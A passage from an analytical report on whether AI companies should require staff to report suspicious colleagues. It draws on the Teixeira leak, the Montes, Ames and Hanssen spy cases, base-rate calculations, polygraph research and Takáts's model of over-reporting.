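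No published trial shows whether CORE led to more reports or better ones. Wood and Marshall-Mies had recommended measuring this by recording the source and subject of every report in a central database and by regularly surveying staff about what they saw and whether they reported it. Without both, a fall in reports could mean that staff were ignoring the list or that there was less to report.

### What Jack Teixeira's unit saw

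Jack Teixeira was a computer-network technician in a Massachusetts Air National Guard intelligence unit. From 2022 he shared secret documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, with groups on the chat service Discord. He was arrested on 13 April 2023, pleaded guilty in 2024 and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. His colleagues had seen specific breaches and had a duty to report them, so the case shows what can go wrong even when staff notice an insider.

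The Air Force inspector general investigated the unit separately from the criminal case. The December 2023 report found that people in the unit knew of as many as four instances of questionable activity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. Memos that prosecutors filed in court describe three of these.

On 15 September 2022, a member of the unit saw Teixeira taking notes on classified intelligence. His superiors told him to stop. According to the inspector general, nobody checked what he had written or whether he had destroyed the note.

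A reporting duty could have helped most at this point. If the unit had been required to report any unauthorised note of classified information directly to security officials, those officials could have recovered the note and examined what Teixeira had been opening and printing. His arrest was still 210 days away. A lower threshold for reporting would have added little, because someone had already seen a specific act.

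On 25 October, Teixeira attended an intelligence briefing and asked very specific questions. A memo two days later noted that he might be ignoring the earlier instruction. His superiors told him again to stop exploring intelligence material, and offered him training for an intelligence job. They seem to have seen him as a keen young airman in the wrong role. That was a reasonable first guess, but it was harder to defend after he had ignored an instruction. A rule that sent every repeat breach to security would have taken the decision away from the supervisors who favoured this explanation.

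On 30 January 2023, a sergeant saw him on a top-secret network reading intelligence unrelated to his job. The unit wrote another memo. A prompt report to security could still have shortened the leak, but only by about ten weeks, and it could not have recovered what he had already posted.

At each point, people passed on some of what they knew within Teixeira's unit, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that supervisors and colleagues did not share their concerns above the squadron level. A smaller group knew more and deliberately withheld the full details from security officials, fearing that the officials might "overreact". The inspector general found that three people had understood their duty to report and intentionally failed to do so, according to Task & Purpose. The inspector general thought that if any of the three had come forward, security officials would probably have restricted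 Teixeira's access and ended the leak several months earlier.

The three knew that Teixeira was looking at material he did not need, but the investigation found no evidence that anyone in his supervisory chain knew about his disclosures (Stars and Stripes, 2023). The inspector general named the intentional failure to report and a poor culture around protecting classified information as the two primary contributing factors (Benjamin, 2023, *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks*). In a unit with that culture, a person who reports a breach may expect colleagues to think them unreasonable.

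A stricter duty probably would not have changed the minds of the three. The defence rules already required people to report colleagues who tried to get information their jobs did not require, and allowed punishment for staying silent. MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reported that the Air Force afterwards disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and relieved the wing's commander. The punishments may persuade other units to take reporting more seriously, but the people who feared an overreaction had apparently either accepted the risk of punishment or not considered it.

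Teixeira leaked documents over many months, so even a late report would have protected some of them. But a thief needs to copy a complete set of model weights only once, so at an AI company the September report might have been useful and the January one too late to help.

### Which reasons for silence a penalty can fix

A penalty for silence works best against the assumption that someone else will report. It makes each witness answerable for their own decision, so a doctor can no longer rely on a colleague to handle the matter. For this to work, the rule must require each witness to report even if someone else already has. The company will then receive duplicate reports, but it can easily merge them.

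A penalty for not reporting can also somewhat reduce the effect of loyalty. Theodore Sarbin, a psychologist who reviewed the research for PERSEREC in 2001, argued that people learn from childhood to regard informing on their peers as a serious wrong. He thought that ordinary civility also discourages people in offices from discussing a colleague's spending or drinking. He doubted that any written policy could overcome this except for egregious conduct. A penalty still gives a reluctant friend an excuse, because they can say they had no choice. The excuse is more convincing when the rule names the specific act to be reported. If the rule only tells people to report doubts about a colleague, a friend who reports an expensive holiday has still made a personal judgement, and the colleague will know it.

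Penalties don't help employees judge whether something like a colleague's divorce matters to security. Under threat of dismissal, some will report everything to protect themselves, while others will avoid learning about their colleagues' lives so that they have nothing to report. Clear examples are more useful, and the focus groups asked for ordinary cases rather than stories about famous spies.

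Supervisors feared that the security office would overreact to a report. One joked about reporting a subordinate, "With Security, it's the death penalty!" They preferred to take problems to human resources, which had a range of milder responses. Their fear had some basis, because others in the focus groups described the security office as the quickest way to remove an unwanted employee. Punishing silence harshly can make this fear worse, because staff may conclude that the company will treat the person they report harshly too. They may then meet the requirement with a vague or softened report. Teixeira's colleagues withheld details, and an employer would find it much harder to prove that someone gave an incomplete account than that they gave none.

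A penalty for not reporting doesn't change the minds of people who think reporting is useless. A supervisor in Wood and Marshall-Mies's study had worked up the courage to tell an investigator that a woman at work should not hold a clearance. The investigators dismissed her concern, and the woman had a breakdown soon afterwards. The supervisor said she would think two or three times before reporting again. Co-workers wanted at least an email confirming that the security office had received their information. Hearing nothing back is particularly discouraging when reporting is mandatory, because staff have taken a risk on the office's orders and don't know whether anyone read the report.

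Penalising silence also doesn't remove the fear of retaliation, which has some basis. In the 1992 federal survey, two-fifths of those who reported wrongdoing said they had suffered retaliation or been threatened with it. Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013) found that employees were more likely to report misconduct internally when both their supervisor and their co-workers behaved ethically. Fear of retaliation explained part of this pattern in two of their three studies. A strict policy from the chief executive may therefore achieve little in a team that treats reporting as betrayal. Robert Giacalone, who also reviewed research for PERSEREC in 2001, wrote that people are less likely to report someone they depend on. At an AI company, that might be a senior researcher who controls their computing budget or next promotion.

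Specialists still disagree about penalties. Some experts interviewed for PERSEREC (2019) thought the government was not holding staff accountable for failing to report, and that this might contribute to underreporting. The experts also recommended clearer policy, training based on realistic scenarios, and better relationships between supervisors and security managers, largely as Wood and Marshall-Mies had proposed 16 years earlier. Penalties are compatible with these measures if employers punish staff only for failing to report clearly defined acts that they directly observed.

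### Anonymous channels and offers of help

An anonymous channel can reduce the fear of retaliation, but it is awkward to combine with a penalty for not reporting, because an employee who sends an anonymous tip cannot later prove that they complied. NCIS's *Espionage*, a leaflet from the US Navy's investigative service, describes reporting a reasonable concern as a duty and advertises anonymous tips by text, website and phone app. One solution would be a receipt code that the employee could show if the employer later accused them of not reporting.

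Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended confidentiality, although they called it "anonymity". Security managers would know who made the report, but nobody else would. This allows an investigator to ask further questions and makes it easier to credit the reporter, but confidentiality is also easier to break than anonymity. A co-worker in the focus groups said that people somehow find out who reported. In a team of six, the details of an observation may identify the only person who could have made it.

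There is little direct evidence on whether anonymity increases useful reports about insiders. The hotlines in the 2003 study attracted few security reports, but they were designed for other subjects, so they are weak evidence of how a dedicated channel would perform. California has required the largest AI developers to provide anonymous channels only since January 2026, and these are mainly for complaints about the employer.

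The case for a supportive response is also based mostly on interviews. At about a third of the agencies, officials told Wood and Marshall-Mies that the government should present reporting as a way to help colleagues early, and should give some protection to people who came forward about their own problems. Many thought zero-tolerance policies discouraged staff from reporting themselves or others. Jeffrey Carney, who was convicted of spying, said from prison that he wished someone had told his supervisor he was struggling. He thought this would have stopped him, at least for a while.

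Carney's account is one man's view of what might have happened, and an offer of counselling would not deter a well-trained plant or someone who wants the money. But it could reach an employee whom a recruiter is threatening, or whose debts make a bribe attractive. Colleagues are more likely to pass on worries about such an employee if they can do so without starting an investigation. A company could let them take their concerns to an employee-assistance adviser, who would refer a concern to security only if it involved a threat, an approach from a recruiter or a breach of the controls on sensitive material.

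## What happened when someone did report a spy?

Ana Montes, Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen each spied for years from inside a US intelligence agency, and in each case someone who knew the spy raised a suspicion before the arrest. Montes kept her job for more than five years after a colleague reported her, Ames for more than four and Hanssen for about ten. Each case led to an official review, so we can follow what happened to the reports.

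### Ana Montes at the Defense Intelligence Agency

Montes was a leading Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces intelligence for the US military. Cuban intelligence had recruited her in late 1984, the year before she joined. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005), a background check completed in 1986 raised several concerns, including a falsified master's degree. Officials could not agree whether this was a security or a personnel problem, and took no formal action.

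On 24 February 1996, Cuban fighter jets shot down two small planes belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a group of Cuban exiles in Florida. The day before, Montes had arranged for US officials to debrief representatives of a Washington think tank that had just taken retired American officers to Cuba. Within about a day of the attack, someone from the think tank told the press that the US government shared the blame.

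One of Montes's co-workers suspected that Cuban intelligence had orchestrated the events to influence American opinion, and that Montes had helped. He knew that she opposed US policy on Cuba. He had also heard that during the crisis she took a phone call at the Pentagon, became visibly agitated and went home at 8 p.m., two hours early. In April he reported his concerns to the DIA.

He had inferred her disloyalty from her opinions, her mood and the timing of events, none of which a narrow duty would have required him to report. The known grounds for his report did not include money, missing documents or a meeting with a Cuban officer. He was still right that she worked for Cuba, whether or not his theory about the attack was correct.

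A DIA investigator interviewed Montes on 13 November, seven months after the report. At first she thought the interview was part of the routine renewal of her clearance. When she realised it was about the attack on the planes, she relaxed and answered every question satisfactorily. The investigator also spoke to other officials who knew about the debriefing, and they confirmed her account. He could not substantiate the allegations.

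The investigator had established that Montes described the meeting truthfully, but a spy could have done that too. His interviews tested the co-worker's theory about one event and revealed little about whether Montes was passing secrets to Cuba. Her clearance renewal finished the following March with no security concern noted, and by early 2000 she had gained access to several more sensitive programmes.

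#### The search for a Cuban agent

By 1998, investigators were looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in one of the US intelligence agencies. They had some details, including that the agent had travelled to the naval base at Guantanamo Bay, but at first they thought the agent probably worked for the CIA. They tried to identify the agent through military flight records, but the responsible command routinely destroyed these after six months.

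DIA investigators began to focus on Montes in September 2000. In the published version of the review, the explanation of how they matched her to the profile is redacted. In the FBI's public account, the security official who had interviewed her in 1996 remembered her when he heard about the search, and contacted the bureau. On this account, the old report gave investigators a name to compare with the profile. The report was no stronger as evidence than it had been four years earlier, but they could now combine it with independent intelligence.

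Even then, the DIA's investigators tried to persuade the FBI through personal contacts at its Washington field office, when they should have sent headquarters a formal written referral. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General thought the DIA's lack of standard procedures might have delayed her identification. After the DIA and the FBI met on 13 October 2000, the investigation went very well. The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001, sooner than it wanted, because she was about to join a team assessing bomb damage in Afghanistan.

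A footnote in the review mentions another warning about Montes, which a DIA investigator traced to an employee on loan to the FBI. The investigator concluded that the employee simply disliked her. The FBI was not investigating Montes at the time, so the employee may have had no evidence. The case still shows that a reporter's dislike of someone doesn't settle whether that person is innocent.

### Aldrich Ames at the CIA

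Ames specialised in Soviet operations. He began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985, and that June he identified about ten of the most important Soviet sources working for the United States. By autumn 1986 the CIA knew that as many as 30 CIA and FBI operations had failed or run into trouble. The Soviet authorities executed ten of the people Ames betrayed, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), which drew heavily on an investigation by the CIA's inspector general.

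Ames worked in Rome from 1986 to 1989, where several colleagues noticed that something was wrong. One called his spending "blatantly excessive". A subordinate suspected that he was not reporting all his meetings with a Soviet official. She searched the office database and concluded that she was right, but did not tell a senior manager. The station's security officer raised Ames's spending and drinking with the senior CIA officer in Rome. Ames had let people believe that his Colombian wife, Rosario, came from a wealthy family. That explanation seems to have satisfied them, and nobody put the concerns in his file.

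#### The report about his money

In November 1989, a CIA employee who knew Aldrich Ames well told the agency's Counterintelligence Center that Ames was living beyond his means. Ames had seemed to have little money before he went to Rome, but had since bought an expensive house in Virginia. The employee also knew that the family of Ames's wife, Rosario, was not rich and that Ames had known about the operations that failed.

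This was much easier to check than the report about Montes. An investigator soon found that Ames had paid $540,000 for the house, with no record of a mortgage, although he earned less than $70,000 a year. The enquiry then stalled:

- In January 1990, the Treasury Department reported three large transactions: cash deposits of $13,000 and $15,000 in 1985 and 1986, and a recent exchange of Italian lire for about $22,000. The investigator left for a two-month training course that month, and nobody took over his work.
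- From March, his managers gave him other leads, which took him abroad. In August a defector described a different supposed spy in the CIA, and counterintelligence staff spent more than a year on the claim before deciding it was unreliable.
- In December, the investigator asked the CIA's Office of Security for a new background check and a polygraph (lie-detector) test. His memo set out the suspicious purchases but also suggested innocent explanations, such as an insurance payment or money from Rosario's family.
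- In April 1991, colleagues told the background investigators about Ames's spending, drinking and careless security. One would not have been surprised to learn that he was a spy. The security officer who assessed the results saw no counterintelligence concern.
- Ames took the polygraph test that same month. The examiners had not seen the background report, and asked whether he was hiding financial difficulties, which was the wrong question for a man with too much money. He failed a question about foreign contacts, came back four days later and passed.
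- In July, a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that Rosario's family was prominent and financially stable. That autumn the investigators put the enquiry on hold.

The investigators did not look at most of Ames's bank records in this period. Officials in the Office of Security later said they had not known they had the legal authority to request them. Ames had prepared for questions about the house by having a notary certify a false letter describing it as a gift from his mother-in-law, but nobody asked him about it.

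#### Bank records and arrest

In 1991, a small team of CIA and FBI staff reopened the search for the cause of the 1985 losses. The team listed 198 employees who had known about the failed operations and picked out 29, including Ames, for closer attention. In spring 1992 it returned to Ames's finances, because he was the only one of the 29 with a known history of unexplained wealth.

Credit-card records in June showed spending of up to $30,000 a month. Bank records, which began to arrive in August, eventually showed about $1 million in wire transfers and more than $500,000 in cash deposits. Many of the deposits closely followed meetings between Ames and a Soviet embassy official. Having a rich wife could explain a large balance, but hardly the timing of these deposits.

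The FBI took over in 1993. It searched Ames's rubbish and his house, tapped his telephone and arrested him on 21 February 1994. The 1989 report was useful because it led the team to examine his finances before anyone else's. The team obtained the first important financial records within a few months of asking for them, so the CIA could probably have had the same evidence in 1990. In the meantime, Ames held a job that gave him access to information about virtually every double-agent operation the United States controlled.

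But a quicker response would not have saved most of the sources. Ames made his most damaging disclosures more than four years before the report. To prevent them, somebody would have had to notice him in his first weeks as a spy, before he had much money to spend.

#### The colleague with an inheritance

In 1988, a CIA employee reported another officer in Ames's division for spending more than his salary could explain. This officer had known about some of the failed operations and had a history of difficult polygraph tests. The same investigator who later handled the report about Ames spent a year on the case. He found that the officer had spent far more than he earned, but that the money came from his spouse's inheritance.

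Both reports concerned an officer who had access to the lost operations and more money than the CIA paid him, and whose wealth was attributed to his spouse's family. The explanation was true for just one of them, and only financial records could show which. The investigator's earlier experience makes his caution about Ames easier to understand, but it also showed that a financial enquiry could settle the question.

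### Robert Hanssen at the FBI

Hanssen, a supervisor who worked on counterintelligence against the Soviet Union, spied for Moscow intermittently from November 1979, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003).

Hanssen's brother-in-law, Mark Wauck, was an FBI agent in Chicago. According to accounts published after the arrest, Wauck told his supervisor in 1990 that the bureau ought to investigate Hanssen. A relative had seen a pile of cash in the Hanssens' house, Hanssen had talked of retiring to Poland, and Wauck knew that the FBI was looking for a spy. The supervisor took no action.

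Wauck had heard about the cash second-hand, and the remark about Poland could have meant nothing. But he was a trained investigator accusing a member of his own family, which few people would do lightly. The FBI could have started by checking his claim against what it already knew about Hanssen. Lichtblau reported in *F.B.I. Failed to Act on Spy Despite Signals, Report Says* that officials had known since the mid-1980s that Hanssen repeatedly mishandled classified information, and had not opened an investigation. Careless handling of secrets is common and seldom means espionage, but together with unexplained cash it would have justified checking Hanssen's bank accounts.

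The inspector general's staff found that the FBI supervised Hanssen very little and was reluctant to suspect its own employees of spying, according to CBS News' *FBI's Blind Eye Aided Spy*. When the FBI later searched for the source of its losses, it focused on an innocent CIA officer, Brian Kelley. It identified Hanssen after buying material from a Russian source, including a recording of Hanssen's voice, and arrested him in February 2001, two months before his mandatory retirement.

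The public knows less about how officials handled the warning about Hanssen than about the other two warnings. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General conducted more than 200 interviews and wrote a 674-page report, but the report is top secret and the public has only a 31-page summary. Nobody can say with confidence what an enquiry in 1990 would have found, but the supervisor's inaction is harder to defend than the DIA's response to the report about Montes, which at least led to interviews.

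### How typical are these cases?

The broadest studies of American spies come from PERSEREC, which has kept a database on these spies since 1987. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) used its files on 173 people, compiled largely from public sources. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) extended the period to 2015.

Like the court cases from AI companies, such a database leaves out insiders who were never caught, so it can't show how often reports from colleagues work. It also leaves out people whose employers quietly dismissed them. If colleagues notice some kinds of spy but tend to miss others, the kinds they miss will be under-represented among the people caught, and a count of successful reports will make colleagues look more observant than they are.

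Recording a single cause for each case would also be misleading. The CIA looked for a spy because its sources were disappearing, examined Ames's finances because a co-worker had reported him, and identified him from bank records, so any of the three could reasonably be recorded as the cause. Other cases were simpler. Information from a KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, led to Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer who had also betrayed Soviet sources.

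Sometimes a personal report does start a successful investigation. John Walker ran the spy ring that included the navy's Jerry Whitworth. Walker's former wife reported him to the FBI in November 1984, but the agent who took her statement thought little of it. It sat in a file for months before the FBI sent it to its office in Norfolk, Virginia, near Walker's home. Agents arrested Walker in May 1985.

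The Montes, Ames and Hanssen cases are an even less representative sample than the database, because governments commission long reviews of disasters. When a House committee asked for the Montes review, it suggested the Ames and Hanssen reviews as models. Suppose colleagues report 20 real spies. Investigators promptly catch 15, but the other five remain in place for years and Congress demands an inquiry into each of those five. Every inquiry would find a mishandled report, even though investigators had handled three-quarters of the cases well.

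#### What the signs looked like beforehand

Early signs of spying look clearer in hindsight. Ames's drinking, his questions about other people's cases and his new house look like one pattern to anyone who knows he was a spy, but his colleagues saw them one at a time. By his own account, other officers drank far more heavily. Members of the joint CIA and FBI team put Ames on their lists of suspects in 1991, but some of them suspected other people more.

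In October 1988, the investigator who later examined Ames's finances was looking for a possible spy in one CIA office. He had reviewed 90 employees and identified ten suspects, and complained that there were "so many problem personalities" that none stood out. None of the ten had any known connection to the lost operations. If one of them had turned out to be the spy, a later review would probably have described that person's problems as obvious warnings.

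Plenty of loyal academics and officials also shared Montes's dislike of US policy on Cuba, and some of them presumably left work early during a crisis, as she did. A review of a single spy cannot show how many loyal people behaved the same way.

This objection doesn't apply to some criticisms, because they don't depend on knowing who was guilty. Nobody took over the investigator's work while he was on his course, and the polygraph examiners did not have the background report. A competent manager could have corrected both problems at the time without believing that Ames was a spy.

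### Did the agencies need more reports or better handling?

| | Montes | Ames | Hanssen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reported | A co-worker, April 1996 | A co-worker, November 1989 | His brother-in-law, 1990 |
| Grounds | Opinions, odd behaviour and timing | Sudden wealth | Cash at home and a remark about Poland |
| First response | Interviews, seven months later | Checks of property and Treasury records | None |
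| From report to arrest | 5 years 5 months | 4 years 3 months | About 10 years |
| What identified the spy | Intelligence about a Cuban agent | Bank records | Material from a Russian source |

The case for more reports rests mainly on Ames's time in Rome. If his subordinate had reported that records of his Soviet contacts were missing, the CIA would have had a specific breach to investigate before it received the report about his money. The FBI's Washington field office also had records of many meetings in 1985 and 1986 that Ames had never officially reported, but nobody compared them with his reports until 1992. A narrow duty to report undeclared contacts with foreign officials would have covered what the subordinate found.

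Yet a narrow duty would not have covered any of the three reports in the table. Each rested on slight or indirect grounds but pointed to a real spy. This is the best evidence the cases offer for a low reporting threshold. It is weaker evidence for punishing people who don't report, because the published accounts don't suggest that fear of a penalty persuaded any of the three people to come forward. The Defense Department did, however, already require co-workers to report when Montes's colleague did so.

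More reports of the same kind might not have helped much with Montes or Hanssen. The DIA had looked into one vague allegation about Montes, and a second complaint about her politics would have given the investigator nothing new to check. The FBI already knew about Hanssen's security violations and had a warning from his family, and its main problem was that nobody had connected the two.

How agencies handled existing reports explains more of the delay, though not equally in each case. It explains most of the delay in catching Ames, because the agency had a specific allegation and a way to test it, but took almost three years to do so. In Hanssen's case, the handling failed at the first step. In Montes's case, it is difficult to say what the investigator should have done differently in 1996. The DIA could make only preliminary enquiries, and an analyst's opinions and early departure would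 have been poor grounds for following her or searching her home.

The more damaging delay in Montes's case probably came later. The search for a Cuban agent was under way by 1998, and the DIA had a record that a colleague suspected her of helping Cuba, but more than two years passed before anyone connected the two. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General blamed rivalry, indifference and poor information sharing between agencies for letting her continue, and a third report about her would not have fixed those problems.

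More reports can also slow investigations. The CIA had one investigator working on the lost Soviet operations, and he lost a year investigating the officer with the inheritance before the report about Ames arrived. In October 1991, the joint team interrupted its work again to pursue a CIA officer's claim that there was a Soviet agent inside the agency. The officer had probably invented the claim to advance his career or make money. With twice as many reports, Ames's case would have waited even longer, unless someone had first sorted the reports by how easily the investigator could check them.

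All three agencies also had help that an AI company would usually lack. They learned from lost sources or foreign intelligence that a spy existed, which gave them a reason to return to old suspicions. A company whose model weights have been copied may never receive such a signal, so it would have to compare a colleague's report with its own access logs straight away.

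## How many insiders and how many innocent people does a lower threshold flag?

The reports about Montes, Ames and Hanssen all pointed to real spies, but nobody has published a count of how many similar reports pointed to loyal staff. Without that count, it is hard to tell whether a lower reporting threshold helps, because investigators also have to look into the loyal staff it flags. Records from banks and child protection agencies provide a partial test, because they show what happens when the law demands more reports.

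### One company under two duties

Suppose a company has 4,000 staff, four of whom are malicious insiders. The base rate, the share of staff who are insiders, is then one in 1,000. Suppose also that the security team has time for 50 enquiries a year, and that an enquiry always establishes whether someone is an insider.

In this example, whose figures are all invented, colleagues under a low-threshold duty report 60% of the insiders and 5% of everyone else during the year. Under a narrow duty, they report only 30% of the insiders, because some never commit a listed act in front of a witness, but they report just 0.2% of everyone else.

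| | Low-threshold duty | Narrow duty |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders reported | 2.4 of 4 | 1.2 of 4 |
| Innocent staff reported | About 200 of 3,996 | About 8 of 3,996 |
| Precision (share of those reported who are insiders) | 1.2% | 13% |
| Insiders investigated, with 50 enquiries chosen at random | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Innocent staff investigated | About 49 | About 8 |

The low-threshold duty flags twice as many insiders as the narrow one, but 25 times as many innocent people (false positives). A report under the low-threshold duty is still evidence, because insiders are 12 times as likely as innocent people to be reported (60% versus 5%). This likelihood ratio of 12 multiplies the odds that a reported person is an insider, but those odds start at 1 to 999, so they rise only to 12 to 999. The duty's precision, the share of reported people who are insiders, is therefore about 1.2%. The narrow duty has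 a likelihood ratio of 150, which gives a precision of about 13%.

### What 50 enquiries can reach

With unlimited investigators, the team would find 2.4 insiders from about 202 enquiries under the low-threshold duty, against 1.2 under the narrow duty. But its assumed capacity is only 50 enquiries a year. If it chooses those at random under the low-threshold duty, it checks a quarter of the people reported and finds 0.6 insiders. Under the narrow duty, it checks all nine or so people reported, finds 1.2 insiders and has about 41 enquiries left for other work, such as following up alerts from monitoring software. The team would find as many insiders under the low-threshold duty as under the narrow one if it could make about 101 enquiries a year, twice its assumed capacity.

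Unread reports also accumulate. After the first year, the low-threshold duty would leave about 152 people unchecked, enough for three years' work. If the team took reports in order, it might not open a December report about a real thief until that person had been running the stolen model for years.

If colleagues notice each insider independently, these averages give the team about a 76% chance of investigating at least one of the four insiders under the narrow duty, and about 47% under the low-threshold duty with random selection. A company could easily see the opposite result in a given year. With so few insiders, it could not tell from its own record of catches which duty worked better.

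The comparison hardly depends on the assumed number of insiders. With one insider instead of four, precision would fall to about 0.3% under the low-threshold duty and 4% under the narrow one, but the narrow duty would still find about twice as many insiders with 50 enquiries. The comparison depends much more on the assumption that colleagues report 5% of innocent staff under the low-threshold duty. If they reported fewer than about 2.4%, and still reported 60% of the insiders, that duty would find more insiders than the narrow one, even if the team chose which reports to check at random. At 1%, the team could check everyone reported and find all of the 2.4 insiders expected among them, out of four.

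The interviews with cleared US staff suggest that 5% may be too high for innocent staff, because co-workers hardly ever reported anyone. But the same reluctance would also mean fewer reports of insiders. Suppose it reduced both rates under the low-threshold duty by four-fifths, so that colleagues reported 12% of insiders and 1% of innocent staff. The team could then check every report, but would find only about 0.5 insiders. A company also can't set these rates just by choosing the wording of its rule. *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens and colleagues, 2022) compared doctors in the United States, where reporting is mandatory, with doctors in Germany, where it is not, and concluded that inconsistencies in individual doctors' judgements influenced reporting more than legislation did.

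The assumption that an enquiry always gives the right answer probably favours the low-threshold duty. An investigator who hears that someone copied files to a personal drive knows where to look, but one who hears about a colleague's opinions or mood may not. The DIA investigated Montes in 1996 and cleared her, although she was spying for Cuba.

### Checking people named twice

A sensible security team would prioritise its cases. Supporters of a low threshold argue that its value comes from combining reports, so the team could start with anyone named by two or more colleagues.

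If colleagues notice things separately and decide to report without consulting one another, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for independent events, gives the share of people who attract several reports. An insider with a 60% chance of attracting at least one report has about a 23% chance of attracting two or more. For an innocent person, whose chance of at least one report is 5%, the chance of two or more is about 0.13%. On average, about 0.9 insiders and 5 innocent people would attract at least two reports.

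About 16% of this group are insiders, slightly more than the 13% of people reported under the narrow duty. Weak reports can therefore become useful evidence when they are independent. The team would check these six people first, then choose 44 of the 196 people named once, which would add about 0.3 insiders. This would bring the total to about 1.3 insiders, compared with 1.2 under the narrow duty, but the team would investigate about 49 innocent people a year instead of 8.

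Sorting reports by content might work better. A low-threshold duty also covers the specific acts on the narrow list, so the team could check reports of those acts first and spend its remaining 41 enquiries on the vaguer ones. If staff were as willing to report the specific acts as they were under the narrow duty, the team would find about 1.45 insiders. A company that sorts its reports well could therefore lower the threshold without losing the benefits of a narrow duty. However, it would investigate about 160 more innocent people for each additional insider it found, and wrong suspicion can harm them.

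#### When reports share a source

Colleagues talk, so a second report may only repeat the first. In the next table, the low-threshold duty is the same, but some people with a single report get a second one from a colleague who has only heard a rumour. The team still checks people with two or more reports first, choosing among them at random if there are more than 50.

| How far rumours spread | Insiders named at least twice | Innocent staff named at least twice | Insiders found with 50 enquiries |
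|---|---|---|---|
| No rumours | 0.9 | 5 | 1.3 |
| One in five single reports produces another | 1.2 | 44 | 1.3 |
| Half of single reports produce another | 1.7 | 102 | 0.8 |
| Half do, but only for innocent staff | 0.9 | 102 | 0.5 |

A little gossip hardly changes the number of insiders found, because the team can still check everyone named twice. But it makes a second report much weaker evidence. In the row for one in five, less than 3% of the people named twice are insiders, so an investigator who treated two reports as strong evidence would be wrong about most of them. With more gossip, the method finds fewer insiders than the narrow duty. The bottom row models a possible case in which a careful thief gives colleagues little to talk about while rumours spread about conspicuous but honest people. The team then does slightly worse than if it chose people at random.

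Reports can also cluster without any gossip, because several colleagues can honestly notice the same unusual habit, which may have nothing to do with theft. For example, the 200 innocent people reported might all come from a group of 400 who stand out, perhaps because they work at night or often visit family abroad. Even if every reporter acts independently, colleagues would name about 61 of this group at least twice, compared with 5 people when suspicion falls evenly on all innocent staff. By starting with people named at least twice, the team would find about 0.75 insiders on average.

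A company can reduce the problem by asking everyone who files a report what they saw, when they saw it and who they have discussed it with. It can then count separate observations instead of reports. An agency that collected only the details Directive 3 requires could not do this reliably. Even with better forms, people may forget that they first heard a story from someone else. Two observations that don't overlap, such as an unauthorised visit to a server room and a false explanation for it, are more informative than two remarks about the same car.

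### The same problem with lie detectors

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) made a similar calculation for polygraph screening of US government staff. It assumed that ten of 10,000 employees were spies, the same base rate as in the company example. It also assumed that the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This favours the polygraph, because the available research did not support such high accuracy.

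| How examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Innocent staff who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| To limit false positives | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

With the sensitive setting, investigators would have to separate 8 spies from almost 1,600 loyal staff. With the strict setting, they would investigate only 41 people, but 8 spies would pass. The council called this an unacceptable choice and concluded that the test was too inaccurate to justify relying on it to screen staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories.

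The table provides a rough check on the assumptions about colleagues. Failing the polygraph has a likelihood ratio of about 5 in the sensitive setting and 51 in the strict one, while the company example assumed ratios of 12 and 150 for colleagues' reports. No study shows that colleagues' vague doubts are more than twice as informative as an unrealistically good polygraph, though colleagues may well be better judges than an examiner because they see a person for months rather than a few hours. If those doubts are less informative than assumed, the low-threshold duty would perform worse than the example suggests.

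The council also explained that a weak test can be worth using when a more accurate one is available for people who test positive, as in some medical screening for rare diseases. It knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph, and advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee. An AI company is better placed to follow up a colleague's report of copying or account misuse, because its logs may show whether the report is true. Logs are much less useful for checking a report that someone seems resentful or rich.

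The council saw good theoretical reasons to combine several weak screening methods but found no serious research on doing so. One difficulty is that suspicion raised by one method can affect the result of the next. The council cited evidence that truthful people may show the same physical responses as liars when others believe they are guilty. If a company polygraphed staff whom colleagues had reported, an innocent person might fail because they knew they were suspected. The failed test would look like independent support for the report, even though the report had helped cause the failure.

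Neither calculation includes deterrence. The council thought polygraph screening could discourage violations and prompt confessions if employees believed it worked, whether or not it did. A reporting duty could similarly deter a thief who expected colleagues to speak up. The council also warned that too much confidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax other precautions. A company could make the same mistake if it treated many reports as proof that its staff were vigilant.

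### Takáts's model of excessive reporting

US banks must tell the government about transactions they find suspicious, and can face heavy fines if they don't. They face no fine for reporting a legal transaction. The economist Előd Takáts, then at Princeton University, studied what happens when those fines rise. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, set out a model with one bank, one government and one transaction:

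1. The transaction is either legal or money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor it and receive a signal, which is more often high for laundering and low for a legal transfer but is sometimes wrong.
2. The bank decides whether to file a report. Filing has a small cost, and a report can't convey how suspicious the bank was.
3. The government decides how hard to investigate, knowing only whether the bank filed a report.
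4. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

Consider a bank that has seen a low signal. The transaction looks innocent, but there is a small chance, q, that it is laundering. Let d be the chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering, F the fine and c the cost of filing. The bank will stay silent only if the fine it expects is no greater than the cost of a report:

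q × d × F ≤ c

Suppose that 1% of transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. A transaction that looks innocent then has about a 0.11% chance of being laundering. If the government uncovers 1% of unreported laundering and a report costs $100 to file, the bank will report even these transactions once the fine for failing to report laundering exceeds about $8.9 million.

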